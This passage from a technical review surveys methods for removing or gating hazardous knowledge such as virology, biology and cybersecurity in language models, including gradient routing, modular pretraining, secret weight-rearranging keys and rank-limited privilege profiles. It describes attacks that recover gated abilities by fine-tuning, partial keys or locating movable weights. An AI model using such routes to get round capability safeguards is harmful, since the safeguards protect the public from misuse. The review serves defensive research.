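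They repeated the measurement in models with 8 million to 64 million parameters. Larger models leaked less, whatever share of the Spanish text was unlabelled, and leakage in the largest model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% was unlabelled. Every model had the same number of reserved heads and neurons, so the trend doesn't come from giving larger models more room for Spanish. But an eightfold range of very small models is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

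Gradient sizes give more direct evidence of absorption. Shilov and colleagues took a model trained with perfect labels and calculated its gradients on new text without masking, dividing the size of each gradient by the size of the weights it would change. Spanish mostly updated the forget parameters, and English mostly updated the retain parameters. But the retain parameters received updates of similar size from both languages. This seems to conflict with the low leakage, and they suggest that the direction of the updates also matters. Their suggestion fits the one-step formula for leakage, which depends on the inner product of the gradients.

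### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

A more realistic experiment trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The forget set was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text according to Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Articles on other subjects also contain some biology, so the labels were naturally incomplete. One comparison model was trained without the biology articles, and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment.

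The table gives each result as a *compute penalty*, the share of training an ordinary model could skip and still match the tested model's loss. The goal is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Filtering biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filtering biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |

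The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on other subjects because they used the saved compute to train on more text about those subjects. SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and kept more knowledge of related subjects than the broad filter, but it was less efficient at learning general knowledge.

The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights on a mixture of biology and other text until each model matched an ordinary model's loss on biology. The RMU model needed 50 steps, the narrow-filter model 325, and the SGTM and broad-filter models 350 each. By step 350, the SGTM model had seen 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds as much as in the whole training set. The SGTM model therefore took as long to relearn biology as a model that had seen little of it took to learn it, which meets the standard for removal used in earlier sections.

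SGTM left the model slightly weaker overall, which might have slowed its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when they were about as weak as the SGTM model. The SGTM model still took about as long to relearn biology as the narrowly filtered one, but its biology loss fell faster at first. Some of the biology may therefore have been easier to recover than the total relearning time suggests.

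A developer who wants to serve biology to vetted users also needs the full model to know the subject well. Before deletion, the standard SGTM model had an 85% compute penalty on biology, so it had not learned the subject well in either configuration. Reducing this penalty to 30% required reserving more neurons for biology and letting biology data update more of the shared parameters, namely the embeddings and some output weights. After deletion, this modified model had an 88% penalty, compared with 95% for a filtered model.

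### Several removable modules

Anthropic points out that filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, so serving five groups of users with different permissions would take five training runs. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) introduced gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The method extends gradient routing to cover such cases with one run.

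Each feed-forward layer has a large *core* and one small *auxiliary module* for every reserved subject. The layer's output is

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the core, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and each mᵢ is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module both run, and the module always learns. Three settings control the rest.

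| Setting | What it controls | Value for the story model | Value for the 800-million-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary spread | The probability that reserved text also updates the core and other shared weights | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Core robustness | The probability that general text also runs through one random module and trains it | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Auxiliary factor | How often each reserved subject appears, relative to its share of the data | 1 | 3, or 4 for code |

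Auxiliary spread directly controls the trade-off that appeared in SGTM. Setting it to zero keeps reserved text out of the shared weights, but Roland and colleagues deliberately let some in. Without core robustness, the core works best alone and gets worse at general text when a module is on. If a random module is always on during general training, the core comes to depend on one, and its performance drops sharply when all the modules are off.

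### Compute ratio

Losses on different subjects are hard to compare because each further reduction takes more training than the last. Roland and colleagues therefore convert every loss into an amount of training. They fit a curve Lᵢ(s) to the loss of an ordinary model, the baseline, on subject *i* after *s* training steps. The *compute ratio* of a model M is

CR(M, i) = Lᵢ⁻¹(loss of M on i) / Lᵢ⁻¹(final loss of the baseline on i)

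The inverse Lᵢ⁻¹ gives the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given loss. A ratio of 1 means M matches the fully trained baseline, and 0.5 means it matches the baseline halfway through training.

For example, if the baseline's loss on virology after s steps is 30 / s^0.25, its loss after 10,000 steps is 3.0. A model with a loss of 3.2 matches the baseline at (30 / 3.2)⁴ steps, or about 7,720, so its compute ratio is 0.77. A 7% higher loss is therefore equivalent to 23% less training.

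### Stories about aliens

The first GRAM experiment used a 26-million-parameter model and 2 million children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics had their own modules, and stories on the other 44 trained the core. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five separately filtered models and with a LoRA method, which trains a base model without those four topics, freezes it and adds an adapter for each one.

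They also tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a trained model as uncertain as possible about text from the forget set. Finally, they fine-tuned every model on 128 stories from each removed topic to see how much ability came back.

| Method | General stories | Available topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
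| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The ratios for removed topics look high, reaching 0.78 even for the filtered models, because a model learns most of what it needs to predict stories on those topics from stories about other things. GRAM stayed close to filtering in every column, whereas fine-tuning almost completely reversed MaxEnt. DEMix had the lowest ratios for removed topics only because its models were bad at everything. Its experts had no large common core, so each had to learn basic English from its own stories. LoRA's low ratios may also partly reflect its weaker general performance.

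Sample stories from GRAM show what a module adds. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise. With the alien module on, he meets a small glowing alien in the yard. With it off, he looks out of the window and sees tiny robots working in the fields.

On the same stories, raising the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 improved the ratio for available topics from 0.88 to 1.04 but weakened isolation. The ratio for removed topics rose from 0.69 to 0.89 before fine-tuning and from 0.78 to 0.97 after it. At the highest setting, removal was therefore about as easy to undo as with MaxEnt.

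The number of modules mattered less. Roland and colleagues increased it from 4 to 20 while holding the total amount of reserved text constant. General performance stayed at about 0.88 and performance on available topics at about 0.9, while performance on removed topics ranged from 0.65 to 0.74. Removal became slightly less effective as more modules were trained on the same amount of text.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

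The second experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The four reserved subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each. Lisp stood in for specialised or proprietary code. The core data included other scientific papers in the same format, so a module could not gain an advantage just by learning that format.

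Roland and colleagues gave an attacker about half a million tokens from each removed subject, a little over 1% of the original amount, and allowed up to 200 passes through them. GRAM, LoRA and filtering performed similarly on general text, available subjects and removed subjects, and all three resisted this attack. MaxEnt removed a great deal of capability at first, but fine-tuning restored most of it. Filtering needed five times as much training compute as the other methods to produce its five models.

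The LoRA result is a serious challenge to GRAM. If the labels are perfect, a base model trained on filtered data has had no training on virology, and deleting the adapter restores exactly that model. GRAM has the same guarantee only if its auxiliary spread is zero. Roland and colleagues note that small amounts of reserved data and a single pass through the data favour LoRA, which may do worse with longer training. But GRAM had no clear advantage in their main comparison.

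The two methods differed more when several subjects were available at once. With all four GRAM modules on, the model did about as well on virology as with the virology module alone, so four modules can provide sixteen usable configurations from one run. Adding four LoRA adapters together made the model worse on every subject, as in earlier merging experiments.

This worked even though training had never switched on all four modules together. Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation, though running general text through random modules may train the modules not to disturb one another's inputs. The shape of the modules does not seem to matter. In a test with 100 million parameters, GRAM gave similar results when its modules were LoRA adapters, although that test did not switch on several at once.

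### Training with half the labels missing

Real training data is rarely fully labelled, so Roland and colleagues randomly removed half the labels from the training data for a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general text. GRAM ran and updated the core and all its modules on that text.

| Method | General text | Removed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
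| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | not given | 0.85 |

GRAM removed far more than the other two methods, with a small loss in general performance. This is probably due to absorption: the virology module had already specialised on labelled papers, so it could take up much of what the model learned from the unlabelled papers. Roland and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. To get good results, they had to shrink each module to about an eighth of its usual size and make the core slightly smaller.

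This is GRAM's most useful result, but random omissions are an easy case. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as virology in an unusual style or language, and a module trained on the labelled examples may not absorb those. Roland and colleagues list such systematic errors as an open question. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies a related problem in reinforcement learning, where monitors consistently miss some bad behaviour. It routes the behaviour into an adapter on a frozen pretrained model.

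### What happens in larger models

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion and keeping reserved text at 1% of the general text. They compared configurations in which only virology remained available. GRAM and LoRA gave results close to those of filtering at every size, and the compute ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which help on every subject, while larger models learn more that is specific to each subject and so lose more when that training is missing.

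Fine-tuning also restored a smaller share of the lost ability in larger models. This is weaker evidence, because the attacker had half a million tokens at every model size, while the training data grew from about 1 billion tokens to 100 billion. An attacker whose resources grew with the model might restore more.

At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did better on virology than expected from the trend, probably because the researchers had changed how they combined gradients from several small batches. With the earlier method, used for the smaller models, general text diluted the modules' updates, so they trained the modules on extra reserved text to compensate. They fixed the dilution for the largest model but kept the extra text. In a check at 200 million parameters, the fix alone raised the ratio for available subjects from 0.75 to 1.11, while the ratio for removed subjects stayed at about 0.7.

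Although the compute ratio falls with size, Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. For example, a 5-billion-parameter model with a compute ratio of 0.3 for nuclear physics would do as well on that subject as an ordinary model of the same size after 30% of its training, or about 30 billion tokens. That could easily be better than a fully trained 50-million-parameter model that has seen only 1 billion tokens. A developer who wants to keep a dangerous ability below a fixed level therefore can't rely on a falling compute ratio.

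### Entangled subjects

Some subjects may be impossible to separate. Cloud and colleagues observe that general biology includes much of the knowledge needed for biological weapons. Removing only the weapons-specific part could leave a model able to work out the rest, while removing more would make it worse at legitimate biology. Gradient routing might improve this trade-off but can't eliminate it. SGTM's 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment shows how much related knowledge can be lost in a broad removal.

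A capable model might also recover a missing subject from material in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues saw this in filtered models, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of SGTM. In an online discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, a reader asked whether removal would still help once models can learn continually and re-derive missing knowledge. According to another comment, removal would at least make the model use more compute, since it might have to read millions of tokens of virology first. This would protect against casual misuse better than against a well-funded laboratory.

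### Loss and dangerous ability

The results for SGTM and GRAM all come from measuring how well a model predicts text. Shilov and colleagues explain that their models are too small to give meaningful scores on tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP. A higher loss on virology papers probably means less knowledge of virology, but a developer can't infer from it whether the model could still help with a particular harmful task.

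In the Wikipedia model, SGTM raised the loss on individual tokens broadly across biology text, so a few extreme errors can't account for the higher average. In GRAM's examples, the loss rose mainly on specialised terms such as "fission" and hardly changed on ordinary words. These examples are weaker evidence than the Wikipedia measurement because Roland and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

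### Models beyond 5 billion parameters

GRAM's largest models have 5 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only one model per method at 2 billion and at 5 billion. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* extends gradient routing to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning. Those models had already finished pretraining, so the results don't show whether a much larger model would keep a subject in its modules while learning everything else. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not applied the method to its production models.

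### Instruction tuning after modular pretraining

Developers train commercial language models further after pretraining, to make them follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this further training would strengthen or weaken the separation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give some reason for concern in *Navigating by Old Maps*. They fine-tuned two ordinary models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, and tracked which components each task relied on. These components changed substantially during fine-tuning, even for some tasks the models already did well. The changes were larger in attention layers than in feed-forward layers.

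GRAM's modules are in the feed-forward layers, which may make them more stable than SGTM's reserved attention heads. But neither of the models Chen and colleagues studied had undergone modular pretraining, so the evidence is indirect. If the virology module is switched on during instruction tuning, some virology knowledge could move into the core. Deleting the module first would prevent this, but the developer would then have to tune each configuration separately and lose much of the saving from training only one model.

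## Keys and privilege levels inside one set of weights, 2026

A developer who trains a model with GRAM still has to delete the restricted modules before publishing it. Two methods from 2026 leave every weight in place. El Feghali and colleagues publish all the weights but hide a capability behind a secret rearrangement of them. Vanagas and colleagues keep the weights on the developer's servers and limit how much of each weight matrix a user's requests can use.

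### Access by security domain

Both methods accept a weaker guarantee than one that already existed for a simpler design. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, considered a company that wants to train a coding assistant on all its repositories, although each engineer may read only some of them. They divide the training data into *security domains*, for example one per repository, and give each user an access policy, which lists the permitted domains. They then require *non-interference*, a standard from computer security under which forbidden data must have no effect at all on what the user receives. Let D and D′ be two training sets that agree on every domain in the policy a. For every request x,

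M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x)

where M_D(a, x) is the model's probability for each possible output after training on D.

To meet this condition, Tiwari and colleagues train a separate adapter for each domain on top of a frozen model trained only on public data. For each request, a gate picks the three most relevant of the adapters the user may access, and the system combines their predictions. The gate uses information only from permitted domains, because if it had learned from all of them, its choice between two permitted adapters could reveal something about a forbidden domain.

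The tests used GPT-2, with 50 Reddit communities as the domains. Perplexity was 38% lower than with the public model alone when a user could access all the domains, and 11.5% lower on average when a user could access only one. Fine-tuning one model on all the data lowered perplexity by 48% but gave no protection. Responses took at most 1.9% longer, although running three adapters in parallel required three GPUs.

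The guarantee depends on the data's source, not its subject. If two domains both contain virology, a user with access to either can get virology information from the model, and nothing restricts what the public base model can already produce. Training on one domain also can't improve the adapter for another.

### A key that rearranges the weights

El Feghali and colleagues use a key that swaps attention heads and neurons between layers, moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights with it. For the 180-million-parameter model, a key consists of 2 head swaps and 878 neuron swaps. In Qwen3-8B, which had not been trained for such a key, random swaps covering 5% of the parameters lowered the MMLU score from 74.7% to 50.8%.

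During joint pretraining on English web text, El Feghali and colleagues update the weights that the key moves using only the keyed configuration's gradients. They update all the other weights using an equal mixture of both configurations' gradients. The public configuration still uses the movable weights, but its gradients don't update them, so it can lower its loss only through the rest of the network. This is meant to make the public configuration less sensitive to later changes in the movable weights.

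The second stage trains the private capability by freezing the other weights and updating the movable ones through the keyed configuration. This can still disturb the public configuration, because both configurations use the movable weights, but in different positions.

Suppose a network has two movable weights, p and q, both equal to 1. The public configuration outputs p·x₁ + q·x₂. The keyed configuration swaps them and outputs q·x₁ + p·x₂. Training the keyed configuration to output 1.5 on the input (1, 0) raises q to 1.5. The public configuration still outputs 1 on (1, 0), so the new behaviour has not leaked. But its output on (0, 1) has risen from 1 to 1.5, which is interference.

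To limit such changes, El Feghali and colleagues add a penalty to the private training loss:

L = L_private + β · KL(P_before ‖ P_after)

P_before and P_after are the public configuration's next-token probabilities before and after private fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The main experiments used β = 0.1. Smaller values of β let the keyed configuration learn more Spanish but changed the public configuration more.

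The penalty uses English web text, so it guards against interference but doesn't directly prevent leakage. The public configuration could get better at Spanish without being penalized, as long as its English stayed the same. It probably fails to learn Spanish because the swaps leave the newly trained heads and neurons in the wrong layers for it.

Computing the penalty requires a frozen copy of the pretrained model. El Feghali and colleagues also tried replacing the penalty with ordinary training on English text in both configurations. This saved memory and improved the keyed configuration's Spanish, but it preserved the public configuration slightly less well.

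### Languages, biographies and instructions

The Spanish experiment used a 650-million-parameter model and 4 billion tokens of Spanish, and a similar run with Portuguese gave similar results. When the prompt was the Spanish for "The capital of Spain is", the keyed configuration continued in fluent Spanish, though it did not name Madrid as the capital. The public configuration repeated fragments of the prompt. In the biography experiment, the public configuration recalled nothing at any point while the keyed configuration was learning.

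For the third test, El Feghali and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model on Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers, and scored it on the AlpacaEval benchmark. Within 500 steps, the keyed configuration's win rate rose from about 50% to over 85%. The public configuration's win rate fell to about 15%, though they describe that configuration as effectively unchanged.

Both statements can be true, depending on which answers the judge compared. An AlpacaEval win rate is the share of instructions on which a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to a reference model's answer. If the reference was a fixed outside model, the public configuration became much worse at following instructions, but the keyed configuration's score would be implausibly high. AlpacaEval's page lists ChatGPT at 86.1% in the standard version of the test, where the reference is an older OpenAI model. A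 model with 650 million parameters is very unlikely to match that, even with a different judge.

El Feghali and colleagues do not say what reference the win rates were measured against. The two win rates start near 50% and end at values that add up to about 100%, as they would if the judge had compared the two configurations with each other. In that case, the public configuration's win rate fell because the keyed one improved. The public configuration's loss on English text stayed nearly flat during fine-tuning, which fits this reading. But loss on web text only indirectly measures how a model responds to instructions. Comparing the public configuration's answers from before and after fine-tuning would settle the question.

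### Training cost and a three-tier model

Running both configurations at every pretraining step roughly doubles the compute. Running the keyed configuration only every twentieth step adds about 5%, and it performed nearly as well. The public configuration of the smaller model also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss.

The key for the 180-million-parameter model could fit in about 6 kilobytes, compared with 3 megabytes for a LoRA adapter that learned Spanish about as well. But the keyed model's published file contains the private knowledge, so attackers can try to extract it, which they can't do when a developer withholds an adapter. If the key leaks, the developer can't change it for copies that people have already downloaded.

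El Feghali and colleagues also built a small model with three keys, each moving a different 5% of the parameters. The first key unlocks German, adding the second unlocks Turkish, and adding the third unlocks Spanish. They trained the languages in that order, with an additional penalty on changes to the languages already learned. The model kept its earlier languages, and the public configuration's loss on English varied by less than 0.005 nats. Each tier includes the ones below it, so this design suits ranked clearance levels. GRAM is better for users who need unrelated subjects, because its modules can be combined freely.

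### Attacks on the key

Besides the fine-tuning attack, in which training on half of the biographies recovered none of the others, El Feghali and colleagues tested two more attacks. In one, the attacker knows part of the key. They simulated this by applying random subsets of the correct swaps, drawing 100 subsets of each size. The model recalled almost nothing until the swaps applied made up more than 90% of the key.

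This sharp threshold would hinder an attacker who guesses swaps and checks whether any biographies appear. An attacker might instead track a finer measure, such as the loss on a few known biographies, which could fall before the model recalls a whole fact. The experiment does not test that search.

In the third attack, the attacker looks for the movable weights by their size. After private fine-tuning, the neurons in the key tended to have smaller weights than the others. An attacker who already knew how many to look for could identify them with an F1 score of about 0.54. (F1 combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of targets found, and 1 is perfect.) In the three-tier model, the best score was 0.41.

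An attacker who finds the neurons must still work out which ones to swap with each other, and there are more than 10^2,400 ways to pair them up in 878 swaps. A large number of possible keys is not enough for security, because an attacker may be able to work out parts of the key separately. El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof of security.

The fine-tuning and partial-key attacks targeted only the biographies, whose facts are independent. The paper contrasts its result with password-locked models, which hid general skills. A fair comparison would fine-tune the public configuration of the keyed Spanish model on a little Spanish and measure how much faster it learns than a tiered model never trained on Spanish. Until someone runs that test, the attacks provide little evidence about how well keys protect a language or a skill such as virology.

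### Privilege levels from nested ranks

A developer who keeps the weights private does not need a secret key and can restrict users by running less of the network. Rauba and van der Schaar (2025), in *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Subspace Networks for Large Language Models*, developed the underlying mechanism to save compute. They replace a weight matrix W with a product BA. At level g, the layer uses only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A:

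W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Here b_i is a column of B and a_i is a row of A. Each level contains all the components of the levels below it.

Cutting a network down to a few components after training works badly. When Rauba and van der Schaar trained a small image classifier at rank 64 and then reduced its rank, it was much less accurate than networks trained at the lower rank from the start. Their method therefore trains the network at two levels in every step, the highest one and a random lower one. A language model adapted this way lost about 5 points of accuracy when they halved its compute.

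*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) turned the mechanism into a form of access control. It follows the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that gives each user or program only the access it needs. One part of the system gathers signals about a request, another selects a privilege level, and a third applies that level inside the network.

In one test, Pythia-1B had to decide whether a string of letters contained "aba". Accuracy fell from almost 100% at rank 2,048 to 76% at rank 128. Across the models and tasks tested, lowering the rank reduced accuracy more on hard problems than on easy ones. A system that started at the lowest rank and moved up only when the model was uncertain reached 89% accuracy with an average rank of 291.

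These levels mainly separate easy problems from hard ones. Training uses general text at every level, so nothing in it favors putting chemistry in one group of components and history in another. To suppress one subject, Rauba and colleagues searched for matrices whose rank they could lower. In a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, they found settings that reduced accuracy in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, with little effect on the other subjects they measured.

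Rauba and colleagues also checked whether a low rank removes information from the model's internal states. They told Pythia-1B to refuse a simple bracket-matching task and write a poem about the moon instead. At rank 512 and above, a linear probe could still read the correct answer from the internal states. At rank 64 and below, the probe did little better than guessing. They conclude that lowering the rank removes the capacity itself. This is true of the computation at the lower rank, but the stored weights still contain the missing components, and Rauba and colleagues warn that fine-tuning might recover suppressed abilities.

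### A lattice of user profiles

Vanagas and colleagues apply the mechanism to many users at once. Each matrix they adapt in Qwen3-1.7B is a *control* with ten levels, and a user's *profile* sets the level of every control. One profile is below another if its level is no higher at any control. Under this ordering, the profiles form a *lattice*, meaning that any two have a greatest lower bound, the *meet*, and a least upper bound, the *join*. The meet takes the lower of the two levels at each control, and the join takes the higher.

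With two controls, the profiles (2, 10) and (10, 3) have the meet (2, 3) and the join (10, 10). A user subject to both restrictions gets the meet. The join matters when users with different profiles share their answers, because it is the smallest profile that contains everything either of them can use.

Vanagas and colleagues define three properties of a profile c. Let α be the score from guessing.

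| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Behavioural separation from a subject | accuracy(c) ≤ α + ε |
| Representational separation from a subject | accuracy of the best probe on c's internal states ≤ α + δ |
| Retention of permitted tasks | accuracy(full model) − accuracy(c) ≤ τ |

The tolerances ε, δ and τ set the allowed deviation. The best probe comes from a class the researchers choose in advance, such as linear classifiers. Each accuracy is an average over a set of questions.

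Sharing answers can defeat restrictions that work for each user alone. Suppose two users are barred from biology, one by the profile (2, 10) and the other by (10, 2). Each profile might suppress biology, but their join, (10, 10), is the full model. Vanagas and colleagues therefore require that a subject barred to every member of a group also be unavailable at the join of their profiles. This rule is cautious, since two users who swap answers still can't run the full model. A developer can satisfy it by choosing one profile that suppresses biology and keeping everyone barred from biology at or below it, because the join of any such profiles is also at or below it.

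### Why restrictions combine better than usefulness

On a multiple-choice question, a language model picks the option with the highest score. The *margin* is the right option's score minus the highest score among the wrong options, so the model answers correctly when the margin is positive. In the following invented example, each of two restrictions lowers the margin by a fixed amount, and both together lower it by the sum of those amounts.

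| Profile | Levels | Margin on a forbidden question | Margin on a permitted question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | (10, 10) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| First restriction | (2, 10) | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Second restriction | (10, 3) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both (the meet) | (2, 3) | −0.8 | −0.2 |

The first restriction makes the model get the forbidden question wrong, and adding the second lowers the margin further. On the permitted question, each restriction alone leaves the answer correct, but together they make it wrong. If every permitted question had these margins, accuracy would be 100% under either restriction alone and 0% under both. Vanagas and colleagues use this construction to prove that the damage each restriction does alone puts no useful limit on the damage they do together.

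The security theorem also assumes that lowering a level never raises accuracy. If this holds, accuracy under both restrictions can't exceed accuracy under either one alone, so the separation remains. The assumption can fail because some components push the model toward wrong answers. If lowering the second control had instead raised the forbidden question's margin by 0.3, the combined margin would have been +0.1 and the model would have answered correctly again.

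The assumption failed in some of the researchers' measurements. They lowered one control at a time and recorded accuracy on different groups of questions. Accuracy rose in 383 of the 2,016 comparisons, by up to 4.3 points. The theorem requires the assumption only between a combined profile and the profiles that make it up, where it held better. On questions kept out of the search, combined profiles lost at most 2.4 points of suppression, and none of these losses was statistically significant. The researchers therefore say that security composes approximately.

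On held-out questions, combining the biology and chemistry profiles increased the suppression of biology from 3.8 to 6.8 points and of chemistry from 5.3 to 6.9. But the loss in unrelated subjects, such as philosophy and law, also grew, from 2.9 points under either profile alone to 6.0. Perplexity on general text was 18% above the full model's, which exceeded the researchers' 10% limit.

The damage was larger in SmolLM2-1.7B, another small language model. None of its three single profiles changed accuracy in the unrelated subjects by more than 1.6 points, yet all three together lowered it by 17.1 points. In both models, combinations of separately chosen profiles always exceeded the perplexity limit. Searching directly for a combined profile sometimes found one within the limit, but a developer would have to repeat the search for each combination of restrictions, losing much of the convenience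 of a lattice.

### How much suppression survived on new questions

To find a profile for each subject, Vanagas and colleagues first tested controls one at a time, then built up combinations of the most promising ones. The best score from such a search tends to be too high, because the winning profile often happened to do well on those particular questions. So they split each set of questions in half before starting, searched with one half, and used the other half once at the end.

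| Subject (WMDP questions) | Full model's accuracy, held-out half | Points suppressed, search half | Points suppressed, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 65.1% | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 41.6% | 3.4 | −1.0 |

About half the suppression in biology and two thirds in chemistry disappeared on new questions. The cybersecurity profile, which already exceeded the perplexity limit, suppressed nothing. In SmolLM2, the chemistry profile lowered accuracy by 7.4 points on the search half but raised it by 4.1 points on the held-out half.

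Even the successful profiles are far from separation. With the biology profile, the model still scored about 61% on the held-out questions, where guessing would give 25%, so it would count as separated from biology only if the tolerance ε were about 36 points. The restrictions therefore compose only in the sense that a small reduction in accuracy usually persisted or grew when the researchers added another restriction. This does not show that a user can be barred from several subjects at once.

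For biology, the probe's accuracy fell almost as much as the model's own, so the profile did more than hide answers at the output. But both fell by only a few points, and a probe could still read much of the subject from the final layer. The chemistry probe was too weak to support much of a conclusion, since it read only 34.3% of answers correctly from the full model, which itself got 47.8% right.

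Holding out half the questions also changed some of the conclusions about combining profiles. A combined profile suppressed a subject less than one of its component profiles did in 102 of 180 comparisons on the search half, but in only 35 on the held-out half. In SmolLM2 the number fell from 25 to 17 out of 36, so combining profiles still often weakened suppression there, although it typically strengthened it slightly.

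The researchers had also predicted that profiles which only hide answers would lose their effect when combined with others, which would let a developer detect hiding without looking at internal states. Across thirteen profiles, the correlation was 0.88 on the search half and −0.39 on the held-out half, and they reported that the prediction had failed. Such reversals are a reason to be cautious about Rauba and colleagues' earlier suppression of chemistry and biology, which also came from a search over many settings.

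Cybersecurity may not be as hard to suppress as the table suggests. The full model answered fewer of the cybersecurity questions correctly, so restrictions had fewer correct answers to remove. When Vanagas and colleagues compared only questions the full model had answered correctly, with the same number from each subject, individual controls affected cybersecurity about as much as biology. Chemistry was unusually easy to disrupt.

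### Users who can only send requests

Capability-gated models restrict only users who lack the weights. Anyone who obtained the weights could set every control to its highest level and run the full model without a key or fine-tuning. El Feghali and colleagues call this the main difference between these models and their own method, which they designed for published weights.

Even for users who can only send requests, the definitions concern average accuracy over a chosen set of questions, so a profile could meet them and still give one dangerous answer to a carefully written prompt. Vanagas and colleagues have not tested prompts that adapt to the model's replies. Tiwari and colleagues' definition of non-interference is stricter, requiring that forbidden training data not affect the answer to any prompt. Vanagas and colleagues leave open how to get a comparable worst-case guarantee for configurations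 that share weights.

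## Leakage between thinking and non-thinking modes, 2025 to 2026

Hybrid reasoning models are in everyday use, unlike the keyed and rank-limited models of 2026, which are research prototypes. Leakage between their thinking and non-thinking modes can make supposedly quick answers long and expensive, and it makes the effects of training hard to interpret. It does not expose a secret, because users can choose either mode freely. Researchers have also traced this kind of leakage further into the network than any other kind.

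The four tokens that put Qwen3 in non-thinking mode are line breaks and the markers that open and close a reasoning block. In thinking mode, the model writes these markers itself. The four tokens can influence the rest of the answer only through attention, which lets a model draw on earlier text as it writes.

Zhu and colleagues looked for the attention heads that attend to the empty block. Of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B, about 90% give it less than 1% of their attention, and only seven give it 10% or more. The researchers then ran the model on fixed answers in non-thinking mode and blocked attention to the block's four tokens in the 5% of heads that attend to them most. On a scale from 0 for the usual non-thinking internal state to 1 for the thinking one, this moved the model's state to 0.78. Blocking the same number of random heads moved it to 0.03. A small group of heads is therefore mainly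 responsible for keeping the model in non-thinking mode, much like the small gate in a password-locked model.

### Non-thinking answers that still reason

In October 2025, *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* compared Qwen3-8B's non-thinking mode with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model that has no thinking mode. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-8B's non-thinking answers averaged 4,062 tokens, against 1,729 for the older model. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, its non-thinking answers contained a total of 646 reflection words such as "wait" and "hmm", while the older model's contained none. Qwen3-8B's thinking mode produced far more, 83,703.

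A second language model judged that 92–100% of the non-thinking answers from three Qwen3 models contained reasoning. But the paper's example prompt tells the model to reason step by step, so the user asked for some of this reasoning. The two models also differ in many ways besides whether they have a thinking mode.

A better-controlled experiment fine-tuned one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 80,000 examples of answers with reasoning, direct answers, or a mixture of the two. The table shows the results on MATH-500.

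| Training examples | Mode tested | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflection words in all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | Thinking | 86.7% | 4,341 | 99,149 |
| Mixed | Thinking | 86.1% | 4,539 | 105,655 |
| Direct | Non-thinking | 53.1% | 430 | 0 |
| Mixed | Non-thinking | 77.4% | 2,971 | 64,622 |

The direct answers hardly affected thinking mode, but the reasoning examples greatly changed non-thinking mode and raised its accuracy by 24 points. On the much harder AIME problems, the mixed model's non-thinking answers contained a single reflection word, and its accuracy was only 5%, compared with 2.3% for the model trained on direct answers.

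The researchers tried four ways to separate the modes better, and all of them shortened non-thinking answers. They used more training data, moderately increased the share of direct answers, took the two kinds of answer from different questions, and trained on reasoning first before adding the direct answers. With 20,000 examples, the last method cut the average non-thinking answer on MATH-500 from 2,214 tokens to 870. The researchers suggest that reasoning examples otherwise dominate the gradients and prevent the model from learning to be brief, but they did not test this.

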